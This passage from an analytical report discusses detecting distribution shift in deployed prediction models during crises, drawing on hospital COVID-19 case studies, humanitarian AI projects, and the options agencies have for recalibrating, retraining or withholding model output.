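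Often nobody has recorded these probabilities. Zaytar and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier on satellite data to tell labelled fields from a random sample of all fields. If the classifier gives a labelled field a probability q of belonging to the labelled group, the field's weight is (1 − q)/q. A field typical of the labelled group, with q = 0.8, gets a weight of 0.25, and an unusual one, with q = 0.2, gets 4.

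Under the worst sampling habit in each region, combining these weights with prediction-powered estimation gave a largest average error of 0.07. A common alternative, testing the map on separate 5-kilometre blocks, gave 0.18. It helps little because the blocks contain only fields the team chose to visit. Weighting alone did almost as well as the combination. Individual estimates improved less than the averages, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 89% of the time.

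In those simulations, every field had at least a small chance of a visit. A real dataset from Kenya, which a team collected by driving along roads with cameras on their helmets, was much harder to correct. Weighting lowered the crop map's estimated score from 0.93 to 0.61, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.82. The effective sample size was only 20, out of 2,478 labels. The original score was probably far too high, but 20 effective labels are too few to tell by how much. Zaytar and colleagues also point out that weighting can't make up for conditions that have no labels.

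### Places nobody can visit

Phone surveys can reach some areas that inspectors cannot. They suit poverty and hunger models best, but residents can also report whether their home is damaged. Suppose half the buildings near the fighting have a resident with a working phone, and the map is wrong about 30% of those and 50% of the rest. Adding a random phone sample raises the estimate of the map's overall error rate from 10% to 20%. The true rate is 25%, so this removes two-thirds of the bias. Some bias remains because the shelling that destroys homes also cuts off phones. Calling households that the agency had interviewed before the crisis would help, since it could then compare those who answer with those who don't.

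Sentinel sites are fixed places where local staff report outcomes regularly. They are better for detecting changes in a model's accuracy than for measuring its accuracy across a whole region. If the model's error at 20 sites rises from 10% to 30% in a month, something has gone wrong, even if the sites were never typical of the region. An agency should choose the sites before a crisis and include places that are likely to become dangerous. When a site stops reporting, the agency should mark it as missing instead of dropping it or repeating its last result.

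For places with no information at all, the agency can calculate worst-case bounds. If a share u of the buildings is unreachable and the error among the others is R, the overall error lies between

(1 − u) · R and (1 − u) · R + u

In the example, u is 50% and R is 10%, so the error is between 5% and 55%. Sampling uncertainty in the 100 safe checks widens this range to roughly 2% to 58%. Without it, the width of the range equals u, so the range would span only 20 percentage points if inspectors could reach 80% of buildings.

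An assumption can narrow the range. If the map is at least as inaccurate near the fighting as elsewhere, which is plausible but not certain, the lower limit rises from 5% to 10%. The agency can also start from its decision and work backwards. Suppose it would stop using the map if the overall error exceeded 20%. Since the error in the safe half is 10%, the error near the fighting would have to be above 30% for that to happen. Someone who knows the area may be able to judge whether that is likely. If they can't, the agency should treat the map as unverified there.

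## What monitoring has achieved in real crises

Hospitals provide the best evidence on monitoring in a real crisis, because they usually learn within days or weeks what happened to each patient. During COVID-19 this allowed researchers to compare drift tests, accuracy measures and staff complaints, and in the best-documented case nurses gave the warning.

### The sepsis alert in Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. The University of Michigan's hospital used a commercial product, the Epic Sepsis Model, to warn staff about patients who might be developing it. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital switched the alerts off because nurses reported that there were too many.

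Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe this as dataset shift, their term for distribution shift. One of them chaired the committee that made the decision. The shift was a concept shift because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the same model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They lined up the hospitals' records by the date of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

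| Week, counted from the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Second week | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Third week | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Fourth week | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Sixth week | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise occurred because hospitals cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer and sicker patients. If the cancellations had removed only patients without alerts, the original 953 alerts would have covered 14% of the 6,634 patients in the fourth week. The actual figure was 21%, because the number of alerts also grew by 43%.

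A simple chart of alerts might have given a warning a week or two before the nurses' complaints led to the pause. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 9% and 10%, so 15% in the third week would have stood out. But these figures combine 24 hospitals. A single hospital's figures would vary more, and the pattern differed considerably among the smaller hospitals.

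Neither the complaints nor the counts show that the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they point out that even correct alerts can disrupt care when staff are short of time. The case is therefore good evidence that a crisis can make a model unusable, but weaker evidence that the crisis made this model less accurate.

Complaints also reveal false alarms much better than missed cases, because nurses notice the alerts that interrupt them. If the pandemic had caused the model to miss sepsis cases, the hospital would probably have taken longer to notice. Similarly, a family that a poverty score wrongly excludes can complain only if it knows about the programme and has someone to tell.

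### Which signal came first

In the other hospital studies, researchers searched stored data for warning signs afterwards. Most of these studies measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | First signal | AUROC |
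|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts, Michigan | Complaints from nurses | Not measured |
| Emergency admissions, Southampton | Change in the inputs | Fell slightly, some weeks later |
| Chest X-rays, Mississauga | Change visible to radiologists, then a late drift alarm | Stable |
| Deaths in hospital, Toronto | Drift test on a two-week window | Lower without retraining |
| Risk score for US veterans | Fall in precision, in a retrospective study | Stable |

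In Southampton, the inputs to a hospital admission model changed before its accuracy measurably fell. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained the model on 40,309 emergency visits to predict which patients would need admission. Its AUROC was 0.856 on 37,367 visits from before the UK's lockdown of 23 March 2020 and 0.826 on 4,726 visits from after it. The number of people walking in with minor injuries had already fallen earlier in March, when the model's weekly accuracy had not measurably changed.

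That early signal would have been hard to interpret at the time. Duckworth and colleagues also tracked how much each input contributed to the predictions. The contribution of patients' breathing rate rose in March 2020, but it had also risen from December 2019, perhaps because of the flu season, while the model was still working well.

The choice of accuracy measure also mattered. The model's average precision rose during the pandemic because a larger share of patients needed admission. A hospital that tracked only average precision would have concluded that the model had improved, even though it was predicting admission for more of the patients who went home.

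In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. They repeatedly compared 500 recent images with 500 earlier ones, applying the MMD test to the images and the model's outputs together. The test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, but with a delay. Radiologists could see the change themselves because many patients had a previously uncommon pattern in their lungs. The model's AUROC, averaged over 14 findings, hardly changed.

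This stability is only partly reassuring. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the score did not measure whether the model recognised it. The labels used to score the model also came from software that processed radiologists' written reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can distort automatic labels too.

They also simulated changes in the patient mix, with 4,000 images in each set. The test detected the change when they replaced 5% of the new images with images of people aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% when they used images of people over 65. With 500 images in each set, the test did not detect even a large increase in the share of men. A small clinic could take months to collect 4,000 X-rays, and the first wave of an epidemic might be over by then.

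In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals to simulate the use of a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. Their drift test showed no significant change between the pandemic period as a whole and earlier years. When they applied it to a moving two-week window, it raised an alarm in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Averaging over a long period can hide a short crisis, so the length of the window matters as much as the choice of test.

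The Toronto test also detected a change in how often one hospital ordered certain blood tests. It found no shift when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, although Finlayson and colleagues list this switch as a typical cause of dataset shift.

The largest study covers a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationally to score patients by their risk of entering hospital or dying within 90 days. Several of the agency's offices treat the top 10% as high risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores of more than five million veterans a year. The share of patients flagged as high risk who entered hospital or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, or about 18,000 more false positives. Accuracy was 89.9%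 in both years, and the AUROC was stable.

Their figures suggest that most of this decline occurred because hospital admissions and deaths became less common. The share of all veterans who entered hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, but the score still flagged one veteran in ten. It identified about 48% of the cases in both years, so more of the flags were wrong. The agency could have reduced the false positives by flagging fewer people, but it would also have missed more cases.

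A stable AUROC can hide such a change because it measures only how well the model ranks patients. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* reports the same pattern for models that predict death after surgery at one hospital. The AUROC barely changed, but the trade-off between precision and recall became drastically worse.

Some models kept working during the pandemic. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a model that helps doctors decide when to order blood cultures, from October 2021 to September 2022. Although 328 of the patients had COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data, the model's accuracy showed no statistically unusual change. An agency that withdrew every model at the start of a crisis would lose some that still worked.

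### What aid organisations report

Aid organisations rarely learn the true outcome as quickly as hospitals do, and they have published less about how their models perform in use. *Operationalizing AI for Good* (2025), which describes a model deployed with a humanitarian organisation, notes that little published work covers deployment.

*Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact* (Mandefro, 2026) summarises 11 projects for NetHope, a group that supports nonprofits' use of technology. Some of the project teams check their models regularly. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends people cash before a forecast flood, compares forecasts with what happened and adjusts its payment triggers accordingly. The International Committee of the Red Cross reports that POMELO, its population-mapping tool, is much less accurate without census data. But Mandefro describes no specific case in which monitoring revealed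 that a crisis had made a deployed model less accurate.

*The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* (2026), from the Centre for Humanitarian Data at OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, estimates that 68% of crisis data was available and up to date across 22 humanitarian operations, down from 74% a year earlier. These figures are useful for checking the data that such models may use, but they do not measure any model's accuracy. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz include how to flag declining performance among the questions an organisation has to settle when it deploys a displacement model.

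Utkar comes closest to describing a failure noticed in use, reporting that risk indicators were sometimes too low for places with poor data. Utkar does not name a place, date or model for these errors, so we cannot tell how long they lasted or whether they affected any aid.

Organisations sometimes publish poor results from tests before launch. Annan (2026), in *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why*, describes a six-month trial of an AI assistant for displaced people at the International Rescue Committee. Staff in four countries scored its answers, and the pass rate rose from 52% to 77%. Because about one answer in four still failed, a person reviewed every response, and the most sensitive questions never went to the model. The trial was careful, but staff can judge a chatbot's answers as soon as they read them, which is not possible with a hunger forecast.

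The lack of a documented failure is weak evidence that failures are rare. Suppose 10 crisis models failed badly, and each failure had a 20% chance that someone noticed it and then a 50% chance that they published it. Each failure would have a 10% chance of becoming public, so the chance that none did would be 35% (0.9¹⁰). The projects in Mandefro's summary also reported on themselves, and organisations that depend on donors have some reason to keep quiet about failures.

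Nobody can yet estimate from published cases how often monitoring works in humanitarian crises. This gap does not show that agencies fail to monitor their models, because eleven projects are a small sample, and UNHCR, WFP and others may keep records that these accounts do not cover. The hospital results are the best substitute, but they probably make monitoring look easier than it would be in a war.

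### After an alarm

An alarm helps little unless someone has the authority to act on it. Michigan had a committee that could switch the model off. Mandefro finds that the humanitarian projects have not settled whether the developer, the aid organisation or the funder is responsible when a model causes harm. *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sector's AI Governance Crisis* (Nhando, 2026) cites a survey of 2,539 aid workers in which 93% had used AI tools but only 22% worked for an organisation with a formal AI policy. Much of that use involves commercial chatbots, but an organisation without any AI policy is unlikely to have a plan for when a crisis model fails.

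*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, a paper on monitoring chest X-ray models, notes that current health-care guidance links monitoring to a response declared in advance. An agency has four main choices.

**Withholding the output** takes little time or money, but the agency loses whatever the model still gets right. In the roof example, if the programme gives its 500 places after the lockdown to the thatched households, it still reaches 450 poor families, whereas a lottery among all 1,000 households would reach about 375. The agency should therefore withdraw the model's estimate of the poverty rate, which is 40% when the true rate is 75%, but keep the ranking until it has something better.

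The benefit lost by withholding a model's output is often unknown. Nobody measured how many cases of sepsis the Michigan alerts would have caught during the pause. The loss may have been small, since Wong and colleagues note that such warning systems had not reliably improved patients' outcomes.

A recent average can serve as a fallback forecast that is easy to compute and explain, but it also depends on the past. In April 2020, emergency visits in the UK's National Health Service were 57% lower than a year before. If a hospital's daily visits had dropped overnight from 100 to 43, a six-week average would still have been about 91 after one week and 72 after three.

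*Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* compared machine-learning forecasts of hospital admissions with a six-week average. The models beat the average when they were trained on data from after the COVID-19 outbreak and the forecasts also allowed for changes in how long admission took. A simple forecast is therefore most useful as a stopgap until new data arrive.

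Recalibration adjusts a model's scores without changing how it combines its inputs. Kolla and colleagues recommend it for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. Recalibration needs fewer labels than retraining, but the usual methods don't change how the model ranks cases. In the roof example, recalibration would correct the estimated poverty rate, but the programme would still choose the same 500 households.

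Retraining can change the order in which a model ranks patients, but it takes longer. Subasri and colleagues got their best results by retraining on the previous 60 days of data when a drift test raised an alarm, which allowed time for outcomes to arrive. They report that this raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model unchanged. That figure is implausibly large because the AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, which is close to guessing. It had previously scored at least 0.75 for every group of diagnoses they list. The study supports retraining in general, but not a gain of that size.

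Retraining also carries risks. A model can lose patterns from normal times that will matter again after the crisis, or fit a small batch of new data too closely. Its forecasts can also affect the data later used to retrain it. If a hunger forecast leads to food aid in a district and hunger there falls, the retrained model may underestimate the district's risk without aid.

Sending people to check a model's output costs the most and can put staff in danger, but it shows directly whether the model is still right. Utkar describes wildfire detection teams in Australia who verified possible fires on the ground before acting, and says their confidence in the system grew over several fire seasons. Most crises don't allow that much time.

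Kore and colleagues suggest using a drift alarm to decide when to pay for new labels. This saves money only if most alarms are worth investigating. If four out of five alarms come from harmless changes and each check takes 100 interviews, an agency needs 500 interviews for every real failure it finds.

The agency also has to update whom it checks. Suppose it interviews 90 townspeople and 10 villagers a month, matching the mix of people it serves, and the model is wrong about 10% of the townspeople and 30% of the villagers. The measured error rate is 12%. If the mix of people it serves then reverses, the true rate becomes 28%, but the agency will still measure 12% if it keeps interviewing in the old proportions. A drift alarm can at least warn the agency that it needs a new sample.

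In the first days of a crisis, an agency could combine these responses by marking affected districts as unverified, publishing a simple forecast for them and keeping the model running without showing its output to planners. Finlayson and colleagues recommend such a silent trial when a hospital introduces a model in a new setting. In a crisis, the trial would take little effort, and the agency could use the stored predictions to measure the model's accuracy once outcomes were known.

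### When money for upkeep ends

All of this requires staff and money for as long as the model is in use. The Data Entry and Exploration Platform (DEEP) is an example of a project whose money ran out. According to MIT Solve's *DEEP*, the platform began in 2016 to help aid organisations collect and organise the many reports produced in a crisis. It used AI to extract information from text. OCHA, UNHCR and UNICEF were among the agencies involved.

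DEEP has since closed, having failed to secure a permanent budget despite about eight years of use by large agencies. *Please Stop Designing Humanitarian Solutions for Donor Funding* (Vota, 2026) quotes a notice on DEEP's website that attributes the closure to "funding cuts", and Mandefro also attributes it to funding rather than to a failure of the platform. That explanation may be slightly too simple, since a footnote in Mandefro's summary adds that the core partners had moved to other tools.

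DEEP sorted documents and did not forecast crises, so its closure is evidence about funding, not about distribution shift. The closure was also visible, because users who opened the site found a notice. A prediction model could fail less visibly if its grant ended but its server stayed on. It would keep producing maps or scores, with nobody left to collect labels, investigate alarms or retrain it.

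Other projects in Mandefro's summary show early signs of this problem. ICRC struggled to keep the specialists it needed to maintain POMELO and turned to contractors. Catholic Relief Services needs a maintenance budget for the dashboards it uses to forecast food prices. Utkar reports more generally that questions about who will update the data and retrain the model often arise only after initial development.

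Mandefro proposes that donors fund proven tools for several years at a time, with money for retraining and monitoring. Vota replies that even long grants end, and wants developers to name a government or other permanent funder before they start. This could work for a national flood model, but as Vota acknowledges, many humanitarian tools operate across borders or in conflict zones where no single government has authority. A government at war may also be a poor choice to oversee a model that shows who is going hungry.

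A cheaper safeguard is to give each model an expiry date. For example, the software could replace a model's output with a notice that the model is unverified if nobody has checked its accuracy for six months. The agency would still lose the forecast when the money ran out, but planners would know it was no longer available.
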